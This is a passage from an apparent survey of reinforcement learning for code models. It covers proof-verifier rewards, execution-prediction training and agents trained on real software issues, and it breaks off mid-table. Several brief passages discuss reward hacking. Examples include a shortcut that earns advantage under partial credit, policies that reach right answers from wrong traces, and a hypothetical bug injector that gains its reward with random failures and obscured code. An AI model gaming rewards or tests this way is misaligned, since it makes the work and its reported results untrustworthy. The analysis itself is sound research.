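| Proof that assumes its conclusion | −2 or less |

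The large bonus for a complete proof avoids the problem that partial credit caused in the largest-sum task, where the shortcut got an advantage of +0.48. If the one correct program in the group had scored 3 instead of 1, the shortcut's advantage would have been −0.09.

Ma and colleagues trained a 35B mixture-of-experts model from the Qwen series, which could run the verifier and revise its work over up to 20 turns. They compared their reward with a yes-or-no reward in the same environment, with the same settings and number of training steps. The figures are the share of held-out tasks on DafnyBench, a set of human-written Dafny programs, that passed both the verifier and the audit:

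| Training | Adding the proof to correct code (%) | Writing code and proof (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Yes-or-no reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Partial credit | 76.7 | 93.5 |

Partial credit helped a great deal when the model had to write both the code and the proof, but made little difference when the code was supplied. Part of the 93.5% comes from a second model, trained only to write proofs, which completed the first model's work during the task. Without this helper the score was 88.7%, still far above the score with the yes-or-no reward, which also included help from a proof-writing model. All these scores come from the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks, which makes every trained model look somewhat better than it is. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 97.6% on the harder task without this training.

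This is the strongest result for feedback from formal tools, and it does not use token-level rewards. Ma and colleagues trained with ordinary GRPO, so the verifier's messages affected the update only through a single total reward. Together with Kim and Yun's equal-penalty experiment, this suggests that RLSF's gains may have come largely from grading answers more finely, and less from showing where the errors were.

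The skill partly transferred to Verus, although training had included neither its language nor its verifier. On a Verus version of HumanEval, the share of tasks with verified code rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

A proof applies only to the program that the verifier checked. Ma and colleagues also used real GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, the model had to write a small Python program that captures the required behaviour and prove it correct. After training, it succeeded on every held-out issue, up from 56.3%. But that program is separate from the project's code. When the model also had to write the patch, with a reward based on the project's tests, the share of small programs that passed verification rose from 76.1% to 88.1%, and the share of patches that passed the tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Without the proof-writing helper, the patch pass rate showed no clear upward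 trend.

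## Training models to predict what a program does

In execution prediction, the policy predicts what an existing program will do, instead of writing code to be checked by tests, compilers or proof checkers. Running the program gives the correct answer and the value of every variable at every step, so a reward can score the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

Researchers train models separately to predict what a program does because learning to write code doesn't reliably teach this skill. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct comes within a few points of GPT-4o on HumanEval+, which tests code writing, but scores 61.0% against GPT-4o's 90.5% on CRUXEval's output prediction task. Debugging depends on this skill because it involves working out where a program's state goes wrong.

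### Understanding code and simulating it

Before building CodeReasoner, Tang and colleagues read 50 CRUXEval items that a general-purpose 7B Qwen model had got wrong. In three, the model had misunderstood the code. In the other 47, it described the code correctly but made a mistake while simulating it.

In one item, a function keeps replacing letters according to a table for as long as the string contains an *a*. The input is "biec", which has no *a*, so the function returns it unchanged. The model explained the loop correctly, then stated that an *a* was present, entered the loop and answered "boic". (The table turns *i* into *o* and *e* into *a*, so even one pass would have given "boac".)

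This is a small sample from one model, and CRUXEval's functions are so short that there is little to misunderstand. Misunderstandings may well be more common in larger programs.

### CodeReasoner

Earlier training sets for this task started from real projects, so they contain code that adds length but little computation. One example defines a class with half a dozen methods for storing variable names, but when run it does little more than add keys to a dictionary.

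CodeReasoner's data generator has a language model write a short function around each of Python's built-in types and their methods. Random settings determine whether the function must nest calls, use other methods or contain a particular structure, such as an `if` inside a `while`. The generator then varies the inputs, replacing strings with random ones and shifting whole numbers by up to 5. The team discarded any case that crashed or returned more than 50 characters.

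The team next distilled step-by-step solutions from QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, which predicted a program's output from its input and a possible input from its output. The team ran the programs to check the answers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on the correct solutions. Finally, it trained the model with GRPO, using five rollouts per question and a reward of 2 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including any answer longer than 4,096 tokens.

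The team also tried each stage alone. The last column averages eight measures, covering both directions on CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench and four kinds of REval question.

| Training | CRUXEval, output (%) | CRUXEval, input (%) | Average of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 66.0 | 59.0 |
| SFT only | 75.1 | 45.6 | 61.0 |
| RL only | 65.5 | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 85.6 | 86.3 | 77.1 |

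Either stage alone adds a point or two, and the two together add 18. The fine-tuned model's results explain much of this. It had become much better at predicting outputs and much worse at finding inputs, because it often reasoned in circles and never answered. In one case it recognised that an argument could be a string or a list, and went back and forth between them indefinitely. (The paper's text says that output prediction got worse, but its table shows the drop in input prediction.)

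During reinforcement learning, the share of rollouts that hit the length limit fell from about 35% to about 5%. Fine-tuning had taught the model to trace programs but not when to stop, and the reward corrected that. The evaluation always picked the most likely next token, which makes models more prone to looping until they reach the limit, so the model trained only with fine-tuning might look better under ordinary sampling.

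The benefit lies in the written steps. A variant that had to answer directly, without reasoning first, averaged 48.9%, below the untrained model.

### What starting point reinforcement learning needs

Tang and colleagues explain the weak result of reinforcement learning alone by the model's lack of knowledge about execution. Later work by much the same team weakens this explanation. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, started from the same model and again tried reinforcement learning without distillation. On the seven measures that the two papers share, the averages were:

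| Training | CodeReasoner (%) | ExecVerify (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| RL only, rewarding answers | 61.7 | 71.4 |
| SFT, then RL rewarding answers | 77.5 | 76.3 |

In the later experiment, reinforcement learning alone achieved about two thirds of the gain from both stages together. The team had changed several things at once, including using eight rollouts instead of five and keeping only questions that the untrained model got right in at most three of ten attempts. The harder questions are the most likely reason, since easy questions produce groups in which every rollout is right. Older datasets were poorly calibrated for difficulty. The untrained model already solved about 70% of a sample from SemCoder, and QwQ-32B failed on 52% of a sample from CodeI/O.

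Distillation is therefore a good start but not a necessary one for this model, which already predicted about 60% of outputs correctly. A model that almost never succeeded would need it more.

### Rewarding the steps

CodeReasoner's reward depends only on the final answer. ExecVerify adds what its makers call white-box questions, meaning questions about the inside of the run. The policy has to say, for example, which line runs after line 5 has run for the second time, or what value and type a variable has at that point. The interpreter's record supplies the answers. With up to ten questions per program, the reward is

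R = 2 × [ (1 − α) × (1 if the output is right, otherwise 0) + α × (share of questions right) ],

with α = 0.5. Each question counts separately, so an early mistake doesn't affect the credit for later ones.

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, score the reasoning itself. Their method, CodeThinker, trains the policy to divide a program into blocks. For each block the policy copies the code, reasons about it in words and writes down the values of the variables. A loop counts as one block, however many times it runs. The process reward is

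R_proc = 2 × Σₜ wₜcₜ / Σₜ wₜ,

where cₜ is 1 if block t and every block before it are right, and 0 otherwise. The weight wₜ is the block's cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent routes through it, which is 1 for plain lines and 2 for a simple loop. A right final answer earns another 2, but only if R_proc has reached its maximum of 2. Any violation of the trace format makes the whole reward 0.

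Take this program with the input [8, 17, 22]:

```
1  def f(xs):
2      low = min(xs)
3      high = max(xs)
4      total = sum(xs)
5      while total >= 10:
6          total -= 10
7      return low, high, total
```

Suppose lines 2, 3 and 4 each form a block and the rest forms the fourth, so the weights are 1, 1, 1 and 2. A correct trace gives `low` = 8, `high` = 22 and `total` = 47, then `total` = 7 after the loop. The function returns (8, 22, 7).

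Now suppose the policy forgets to carry a digit in block 3 and writes `total` = 37. The loop takes off tens until 7 remains, so the answer is still right. Blocks 1 and 2 earn credit, and blocks 3 and 4 earn none:

R_proc = 2 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.8.

| Trace | Process reward | Answer reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Every block right, answer miscopied | 2 | 0 | 2 |
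| Slip in block 3, answer right | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Slip in block 1, answer right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CodeReasoner would give the full reward of 2 despite the slip in block 3. ExecVerify would give 1.75 out of 2, assuming one question per block and three right answers.

The difference matters most when every rollout in a group ends with the right answer. If four of eight rollouts contain the slip in block 3, a reward based only on answers makes every advantage zero. CodeThinker's reward gives the four sound traces +1 and the four flawed ones −1. But it assigns a single number to the whole rollout, so the update also makes the two correct blocks in each flawed trace less likely, whereas RLSF rewards each token separately.

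*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to questions that contain no code. Its method, MIMIC, takes a contest problem with an accepted solution and has a language model rewrite the problem as an everyday story with specific numbers. It also inserts commands into the solution that print intermediate results. The reward is the fraction of these results that a rollout's reasoning reaches.

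### How much the step rewards add

All three papers compare their reward with one based only on the final answer, using models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The CodeThinker figures exclude a special sampling method, described below.

| Method | Measure | Answer reward (%) | With step reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExecVerify | Seven execution measures | 76.3 | 80.8 |
| CodeThinker | Output prediction, three benchmarks | 80.6 | 81.5 |
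| MIMIC | General reasoning | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| MIMIC | Mathematics | 69.4 | 70.5 |
| MIMIC | Code | 48.0 | 47.5 |

ExecVerify has the largest gain, but over nine tenths of it comes from two measures that match the kinds of question it trains on. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 73.0% at naming the next line and from 67.2% to 74.5% at stating variables. Training did fairly little for the model's final answers, as output prediction rose by only one or two points and input prediction fell by three. The policy learned to answer the questions that earned rewards, since next-line accuracy was just 54.6% when the team rewarded only questions about variables.

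Most of CodeThinker's improvement comes from reinforcement learning with an answer reward, which raises its score from 72.7% after fine-tuning to 80.6%. The process reward adds another 0.9 points, 0.2 of which come from making it conditional on the answer reward.

The sampling method adds another 1.1. It builds half the rollouts block by block, checks the variables after each block, drops the weaker partial traces and continues from copies of the best. The method needs the interpreter's record, so it works only during training.

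With both additions, CodeThinker beats a retrained CodeReasoner by 3.4 points at 7B but by only 0.4 at 14B and 32B. Larger models make fewer mistakes, so a process reward has less to correct.

MIMIC's gains from checkpoints are also small. The rise on AIME from 26.7% to 30.0% amounts to one more problem solved. Its general average includes a test set of MIMIC's own questions, but the advantage over the answer reward is still 1.2 points without that set. Checkpoints did better than two learned models that grade reasoning steps, PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, which reached 61.4% and 62.1% on general reasoning. This is good evidence for calculating step rewards by running code when a program for the task exists.

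### Right answers from wrong traces

Rewarding a model for correct answers can improve its answers without improving its account of how the program runs. CodeReasoner raised output accuracy on REval from 60.3% to 84.3%, but next-line accuracy only from 49.7% to 51.4%. The same training raised Llama 3 8B's output accuracy by eight points but lowered its accuracy on variables from 38.8% to 12.9%.

CodeThinker was meant to solve this problem. Qin and colleagues measure a reasoning consistency score, which is the share of a program's blocks that a trace gets right before its first error. After training, the 7B model's average score had risen from 14.6% to 55.1%, and its answer accuracy was 82.6%.

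At most 55.1% of traces can be free of errors, because an error-free trace scores 100% and the average is 55.1%. So at least 27.5% of all answers, or a third of the right answers, must be right despite a trace that fails the check. The true share could be higher, because partly right traces also contribute to the average.

Not all of these answers are lucky guesses, since a wrong value for a variable that the program never uses again doesn't affect the answer. During training, a trace also fails if it divides the program differently from the reference. If the consistency score follows the same rule, some traces with sound reasoning fail only because of their format. That would help explain the very low starting score, since the untrained model got 66.4% of answers right when given one worked example.

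Qin and colleagues overstate their result when they claim that their reward can completely resolve reward hacking. A lucky answer no longer earns the answer reward, but the trained policy still produces many right answers without a fully correct trace. Anyone who uses the policy's traces to find a bug should check the values by running the program.

### Why CodeReasoner has two scores

CodeReasoner's 7B model scores 85.6% on CRUXEval's output prediction in its own paper, but 73.5% in the CodeThinker paper. For the latter, Qin and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with CodeReasoner's two stages instead of testing the original model. They used their own data, the same programs they used for CodeThinker and for retraining ExecVerify.

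| | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Training programs | Short functions around Python's built-in methods | Solutions to LeetCode contest problems |
| Examples for SFT and RL | 17,332 and 18,796 | At most about 4,600 each |
| Teacher | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| Rollouts per question | 5 | 8 |
| CRUXEval, output (%) | 85.6 | 73.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, output (%) | 81.0 | 84.6 |

The last row suggests that the retraining was not simply worse, since each version did better on the benchmark that resembles its training data. CRUXEval consists of short functions that handle strings and lists, much like the original data, while LiveCodeBench takes its programs from contests, like the new data. ExecVerify's CRUXEval score also dropped, from 85.6% in its own paper to 71.9% after retraining.

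The CodeThinker paper's comparison is a fair test of rewards, but CodeThinker isn't the best 7B model on CRUXEval. It scores 76.9%, well below the original CodeReasoner's 85.6%. Training on different programs changed the score by about 12 points, far more than the process reward did.

Prompting has a large effect too. The untrained 7B model averaged 62.1% on the three benchmarks when asked for CodeThinker's block format without an example, and 70.4% when asked to trace in its usual way with one example. A gain measured from the lower figure includes about eight points that a better prompt would add without training.

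### What carries over

Qin and colleagues also tested CodeThinker's 7B model on tasks for which it had received no further training:

| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output prediction in 17 programming languages | 41.29 | 44.40 | +3.11 |
| Mathematics, five benchmarks | 43.26 | 48.59 | +5.33 |
| Writing code, five benchmarks | 72.23 | 72.36 | +0.13 |
| Stating a variable's value and type (REval) | 42.01 | 46.26 | +4.25 |
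| Naming the next line to run (REval) | 47.24 | 44.54 | −2.70 |

Scores rose by 20 points on Ruby and almost 11 on C++, but by an average of 1.5 on the other 15 languages. One of those is Python, the training language, where the score rose by only 1.75 points, compared with 8 to 16 on the ordinary CRUXEval, depending on the prompt used before training. The multilingual benchmark adapts CRUXEval's functions, so the programs are unlikely to explain the difference. The prompt is a more likely reason, which would mean that much of the skill depends on the trace format.

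The average gain in mathematics is also less reliable than it looks. Most of it comes from a 12.6-point rise on MATH and a 10-point rise on AIME 2024, which is only three problems. But the score on MATH500, a representative sample of 500 MATH problems, rose by only about 2 points. A real improvement in solving MATH problems should raise both scores by similar amounts, so the larger rise on MATH may reflect something else, such as more answers in a format that the grader accepts.

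The design plausibly explains the drop in next-line prediction, because a trace that treats a whole loop as one block doesn't need to show which line comes next.

Execution training hardly improved code writing, but it may still prepare a model to learn it. ExecVerify followed execution training with a second round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for the share of tests its programs passed. The average over nine code-writing measures was 53.9% with the second round alone, 54.9% when distillation and answer rewards came first, and 57.1% when distillation and white-box rewards came first. The last two results are the fairest comparison because both models had the same amount of earlier training, and the model trained with white-box rewards scored 2.2 points higher.

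A model can also learn to predict execution without being rewarded for it. *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, describes the Code World Model, a 32B model trained on records of program runs during mid-training, a late phase of pretraining with specially chosen data. The records covered over 120 million Python functions and listed the local variables before each line ran, so the model learned to predict the next program state as it would any other text. Its later reinforcement learning used a variant of GRPO on software issues, contest problems and mathematics.

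In smaller 8B models, adding the recorded runs to the training data raised output prediction on CRUXEval, which tests short functions, from 44.6% to 73.9%. It had almost no effect on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real projects, where the score went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Adding records of an agent running commands and editing files in real codebases then raised the SWE-bench Verified score to 22.1%. These models were not trained with reinforcement learning, which might have helped them make more use of their skill at predicting output.

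The full model scores 94.3% on CRUXEval output prediction in Meta's report and 79.7% in Qin and colleagues' test. Both tested the same model, so the difference must come from how they tested it. Qin and colleagues had it write out the program's execution line by line, whereas Meta's team also tested it with ordinary reasoning in words.

MIMIC's results suggest that the form of the training problems also affects transfer. Reinforcement learning on its story problems raised Qwen3-8B's general reasoning average from 60.2% to 63.8%, while training on the original Codeforces problems lowered it to 58.4%. In a separate check, a Qwen3 model started writing code in 38.7% of its answers to the original problems and 0.7% of its answers to the stories. Zhang and colleagues conclude that contest wording prompts the model to recall familiar programs instead of working through the given case.

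The story problems also raised CRUXEval accuracy from 70.6% to 76.3%, although they contain no code. SWE-RL, which trains on real software issues, likewise improved CRUXEval scores without training on execution prediction.

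## Training on real software issues

A contest program runs by itself in a sandbox, but testing a patch to a real project requires installing the project's dependencies and working out how to run its tests. Most GitHub projects have no such setup that a training run can use. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, avoided this problem in *SWE-RL* by running no code during training. They rewarded the policy for writing patches that resembled the ones developers wrote. Most later research projects instead built the environments needed to run the code.

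### SWE-RL: pull requests as training data

Developers propose changes to a GitHub project through pull requests, which often include a discussion or a link to a bug report. Wei and colleagues collected records of GitHub's public activity from January 2015 to August 2024, copied 4.6 million repositories and assembled 24 million accepted pull requests. They removed those that were empty, very large or written by bots, which left about 11 million. They also excluded every project used in SWE-bench. For reinforcement learning, they selected pull requests that fix a reported bug and change program files.

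The prompt contains the bug report and the full text of every file the developer changed, plus some related files the developer didn't change. The unchanged files are included because in early experiments without them, the model learned to edit every file it was given. The model reasons first, then writes search/replace edits, each with a passage to find and its replacement. It has to find the fault within the files provided, but doesn't have to search the project for them.

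Training started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and ran GRPO for 1,600 steps. Each step used 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems and made a single update. This produced about 819,000 attempted patches, which were not tested.

### A reward for resembling the developer's patch

A rollout's reward is −1 if its edits are in the wrong format. Otherwise, the reward is the textual similarity between its patch and the developer's, which Python's standard `SequenceMatcher` scores from 0 to 1. It finds the longest run of characters that the two texts share, then repeats this on the text on either side. If the matched runs contain M characters and the two texts contain T in total, the similarity is 2M/T.

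Suppose a function returns the number of pages needed to show `total` items, with `size` items on a page. The code `return total // size` rounds down, so ten items at three per page get three pages instead of four. Here are the developer's fix and two others, comparing only the new line:

| New line | Correct? | M | T | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return (total + size - 1) // size` (developer) | yes | 33 | 66 | 1.00 |
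| `return (total + size) // size` | no | 29 | 62 | 0.94 |
| `return -(-total // size)` | yes | 21 | 57 | 0.74 |

The near copy is correct for ten items but gives nine items four pages, one too many. The last version scores lower than this buggy copy, even though it is always correct. It works because rounding a negative number down gives the same magnitude as rounding its positive counterpart up.

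Real patches also contain the deleted line and some surrounding code, which all three would share, so the scores would be closer together, but GRPO's normalisation undoes that. If half the samples in a group are the near copy and half are the correct alternative, the buggy near copy gets an advantage of +1 and the correct fix gets −1, however small the difference between their similarity scores.

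Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage equivalent solutions. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) notes that textual overlap need not reflect correctness, while rewards from running code are faithful but sparse and resource-intensive. The similarity reward presumably works because a patch that changes the right lines usually resembles the developer's more than one that changes the wrong lines. Rewarding partial similarity also matters. When the team rewarded only exact matches, the average reward stayed near zero and the model was much worse at repairs than with the similarity reward, though it learned the format equally well.

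### What the 41.0% took

The trained model resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified in February 2025. This was the best result the team knew of for a model under 100 billion parameters, and slightly above the 38.8% reported for GPT-4o with similar surrounding software. The paper calls the figure pass@1 because the system submits one patch per issue, although it chooses that patch from 500 candidates it generates.

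Agentless Mini, the software around the model, prompts it to list the files that probably need changing, write the 500 patches and write tests that reproduce the bug. The software keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests and runs them on 30 of the new tests. Patches that pass the same new tests form a group, whose score is the number of patches times the square of the number of tests passed. For example, 40 patches that pass the same three tests score 360, while 12 that pass the same six score 432, so the smaller group is chosen. A majority vote within the chosen group picks the patch to submit.

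The system resolved 33.6% of issues with 20 candidates per issue, 40.0% with 160, and 41.0% with all 500. The 41.0% score therefore reflects a large search as well as the model, and a user who can generate only a few candidates per issue should expect a lower score.

A separate test measured only the repair step. The model received the right files and wrote one patch, with no search and no tests to choose between candidates. The last column is calculated from the other two.

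| Model | Correct format (%) | Resolved (%) | Resolved if correctly formatted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 12.2 | 5.4 | 44 |
| The same, majority vote of 20 | 44.6 | 16.6 | 37 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2 | 29.6 | 31 |
| SWE-RL | 95.6 | 34.8 | 36 |

The score rose from 5.4% to 34.8% with training, but the untrained model failed mostly because its edits were unusable. On the 61 issues where it got the format right, it fixed the bug more often than the trained models did, though those issues may have been easier. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better bug fixing.

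The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more informative because both trained models almost always used the right format. SWE-RL led by 5.2 points, or 26 of 500 issues. The same Llama model generated the fine-tuning data by writing reasoning and edits with the developer's patch as a hint, so neither model learned from a stronger teacher.

### Did the model learn to reason more generally?

The more surprising claim in the paper is that training only on software issues improved reasoning in general. Wei and colleagues tested the three models on other tasks:

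| Benchmark | Before (%) | SFT (%) | SWE-RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, from instructions | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, completion | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| CRUXEval, finding an input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, predicting the output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
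| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

SWE-RL's largest gain over the fine-tuned model is in mathematics. It gains 10.5 points under strict scoring, which counts an answer only if it follows a prescribed phrase, but only 2.8 under lenient scoring, which also accepts answers in the usual mathematical box. The other 7.7 points came from following the format instruction, which is useful but isn't mathematical reasoning.

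The gains on CRUXEval are large, but fine-tuning improved output prediction nearly as much. Both models were trained to reason at length before answering, which may be all that output prediction requires. Scores on BigCodeBench-Hard, which tests the use of software libraries, did not change. The 3.7-point gain on HumanEval+ amounts to six problems.

Wei and colleagues also report that supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on average, but this depends on how MATH is scored. Averaged over the paper's five categories, the fine-tuned model is 1.3 points below the original with strict scoring and 0.7 above it with lenient scoring. The better-supported finding is that 1,600 steps of reinforcement learning on a single task did not visibly lower scores on other tasks, whereas fine-tuning lowered scores on both kinds of code writing despite a data mix meant to prevent that.

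### Building environments that run

In SWE-RL, the policy never observed the results of its actions. An *agent* works more like a programmer debugging code. It issues a command, reads the output, edits a file, runs some tests, and continues until it submits a patch or runs out of steps. One rollout may contain a hundred such steps. The update covers only the tokens the policy wrote, not the tool output.

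The project's tests determine the reward at the end, so every training task needs a working copy of the project from the right point in its history. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) identifies the supply of such environments as the bottleneck in training these agents. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists the main early collections. SWE-Gym has 2,400 manually curated tasks from 11 Python projects, and R2E-Gym turned past code changes into over 8,000 tasks with generated tests. SWE-rebench collected 21,000 tasks automatically, and SWE-smith created 50,000 by planting bugs in 128 projects.

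Automating the setup of test environments is difficult because a test command can finish without an error even if it ran no tests. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes a solution that uses two agents. One writes a script that installs the project and starts its tests, and the other runs the script in a clean sandbox. An environment passes only if more than 90% of the expected tests appear and repeated runs give the same results. Templates and a library of earlier successful setups raised the share of projects that the agents could set up from 16.5% to 57.2%, giving over 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages.

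Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited SWE-Gym and found that a working environment can still contain an unfair task. Kuaishou rewrites each task description from the developer's patch and tests because the original reports are often vague or incomplete. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes language-model judges that check whether a solver could work out every tested requirement from the description, and whether a trivial solution would pass. Teams also remove the project's version history because an agent could look up the fix there.

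*Flaky* tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, add noise to the reward. If a suite has 50 tests and each fails at random 1% of the time, a correct patch fails the suite 39% of the time. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, ran every test suite 50 times and removed tasks with inconsistent results, which they trace mostly to calls to outside services and to rounding. Fewer runs would miss many flaky tests. A test that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three runs in a row, but only an 8% chance of passing 50.

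### One reward for a hundred steps

GRPO assigns a single advantage to each rollout, which is crude even for a ten-line program. If an agent spends sixty steps of a hundred-step rollout on a wrong theory and then finds the bug by chance, GRPO reinforces all hundred steps. Golubev and colleagues point to this as a source of noisy and inefficient updates.

Some teams assign credit within a rollout more finely than GRPO does. KAT-Coder-V2.5 used PPO with a value model, which GRPO removed. *SWE-MILE* (2026) assigns credit to intermediate milestones, and *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) derives step rewards from environments that can branch mid-rollout. But many of the best-documented agents still use one reward per rollout, so this cruder method can evidently improve a model.

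Teams disagree about whether to train on rollouts that never finish. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) excludes rollouts that hit the limit on time, steps or length when training its agent, DeepSWE-Preview. An agent may stumble on a correct patch and then keep changing files at random, and rewarding such a rollout reinforces the random changes. Golubev and colleagues found that many unfinished rollouts were loops in which the agent repeated itself, and that when these failures were excluded, training did not discourage looping.

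Counting an unfinished rollout as a failure would answer both concerns, as long as the policy was the reason it didn't finish. A sandbox crash should not count against the policy. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly this distinction by excluding rollouts that failed for technical reasons and keeping the incomplete ones that the policy produced.

Small software changes can also disrupt training. Midway through a run, Golubev and colleagues upgraded the program that generates rollouts, and the new version silently stopped sampling unlikely tokens. Scores rose at first, then fell within 5 to 10 iterations, because the training updates relied on token probabilities that no longer matched how the program sampled. Performance recovered once they restored the old sampling.

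### Two agents from 2025

Together AI and the research group Agentica built DeepSWE-Preview by training Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning. They describe the training as "from scratch" because they did no supervised fine-tuning of their own, though Qwen3-32B could already reason at length and follow instructions. The agent had four tools, for running shell commands, searching, editing files and submitting. It trained on 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks and received a reward of 1 if its patch passed a selection of tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm was GRPO with most of the fixes from DAPO and Dr. GRPO.

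Each training step ran 512 containers at once. This load, combined with parallel experiments, at first crashed the software that managed the containers. The final run took 64 H100 GPUs six days, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. It raised DeepSWE-Preview's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42.2% with a single attempt per issue, averaged over 16 runs. That is slightly above SWE-RL's 41.0%, which needed 500 candidates per issue, although the two began from different models. DeepSWE-Preview reached 59% when generated tests and a trained judge were used together to select one of 16 attempts. At least one of the 16 was correct for 71% of issues.

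The team also reports that training on SWE-smith and SWE-Gym brought little improvement, often because no rollout in a group succeeded. A version first fine-tuned on the work of Claude models did not improve in 100 iterations. The choice of tasks therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the algorithm.

Golubev and colleagues started from a weaker agent, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which often wrote malformed commands. They let it try each task ten times and fine-tuned it on its own 6,548 successful rollouts. Two stages of reinforcement learning with DAPO followed, the second with twice the context length:

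| Stage | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 11.4 | 31.0 |
| Fine-tuned on its own successes | 20.5 | 43.0 |
| First RL stage | 35.7 | 54.6 |
| Second RL stage | 39.0 | 58.4 |

The first two rows again show how much of an apparent gain can come from learning the format. But reinforcement learning then nearly doubled the score of a model that had already learned it. This is much better evidence of a gain beyond formatting than SWE-RL's comparison with its untrained model.

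### Self-play: a model that plants its own bugs

Both agents depended on tasks derived from human work. Wei, Sun and colleagues tried to train an agent without human bug reports or instructions for running a project's tests. In their method, SSR, a single model learns both to create bugs and to fix them.

As the injector, the model gets a project in a container. It must work out how to run the tests, break the code in several files, and then delete or weaken the tests that would reveal the damage. As the solver, it gets the broken project and the reverse of the test changes, which specifies what the code must do. Its reward is +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

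Automatic checks reject badly made bugs. The tests must pass before the change, and enough of them must fail after it. The system also restores the altered files one at a time, and each restoration must make at least one failing test pass, so every file has to contribute to the bug. If a bug passes the checks and the solver fixes it in a fraction s of its attempts, the injector's reward is

r = 1 − 1.8s for 0 < s < 1, and −0.8 for s = 0 or s = 1.

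An invalid bug gets a reward of −1. If the solver makes eight attempts at a valid bug, the reward is 0.775 when one attempt succeeds, 0.1 when four succeed and −0.8 when none do, so aiming for the hardest possible bug is risky. The best target is a bug that the solver has about a 20% chance of fixing on each attempt. When the solver fails, its broken patch can become a new bug for it to repair, which adds the kind of mistakes that programmers make by accident.

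Wei, Sun and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a version of Meta's 32B Code World Model that had not yet had any. After 150 steps on 512 GPUs, 448 of which only generated rollouts, its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. A typical standard error on Verified is about two points, so the gain there is too large to be noise. Both benchmarks use bug reports in ordinary language, which the model had never trained on.

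SSR also stayed ahead of a model trained on the same projects with human issue descriptions and tests. The team concludes that self-generated tasks provide a richer signal, but the experiment doesn't separate this from another explanation, which is that the tasks could be fairer. SSR's solver is given the behaviour that the tests require, while human tests often check things the issue doesn't mention.

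Other comparisons show which parts of the method mattered:

- Training only the injector made the model worse at fixing bugs.
- Training only the solver, on bugs saved from earlier runs, helped less than training both.
- Simply asking for bugs gave trivial one-line changes and the weakest results. Removing large pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with undoing past changes worked best.
- Rewarding the injector only for valid bugs, regardless of difficulty, worked almost as well as the full formula.

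The last result casts doubt on the idea of a contest between the injector and the solver. The changing supply of bugs seems to help, but there is little sign that the injector learned to target the solver's weaknesses. The team suspects that a success rate from eight attempts is too noisy for the injector to learn from.

Wei, Sun and colleagues argue that a sufficiently clever bug injector could stop all progress. It could plant code that fails at random 80% of the time and obscure the whole project so that the solver can't find that code. The solver would then succeed at the rate that earns the injector the highest reward, and learn nothing. A less sophisticated injector could make one narrow kind of bug harder and harder. They therefore recommend keeping the injector close to its instructions and to varied real code, so the method can't simply run for longer and longer as self-play did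 in chess and Go.

### The strongest results in 2026

By March 2026, Kuaishou's KAT-Coder-V2 had scored 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 (*KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report*, 2026). *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports 75.3% on the same benchmark. OpenAI had already stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because of contamination. The scores also don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. KAT-Coder-V2, for example, combines five specialist models, each of which went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

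Comparisons before and after training are more useful here. In *SWE-Universe*, reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward and up to 200 turns per task raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on SWE-Bench Multilingual. Du and colleagues, mostly at Huawei, trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with GSPO inside three existing agent *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its context:

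| Harness | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
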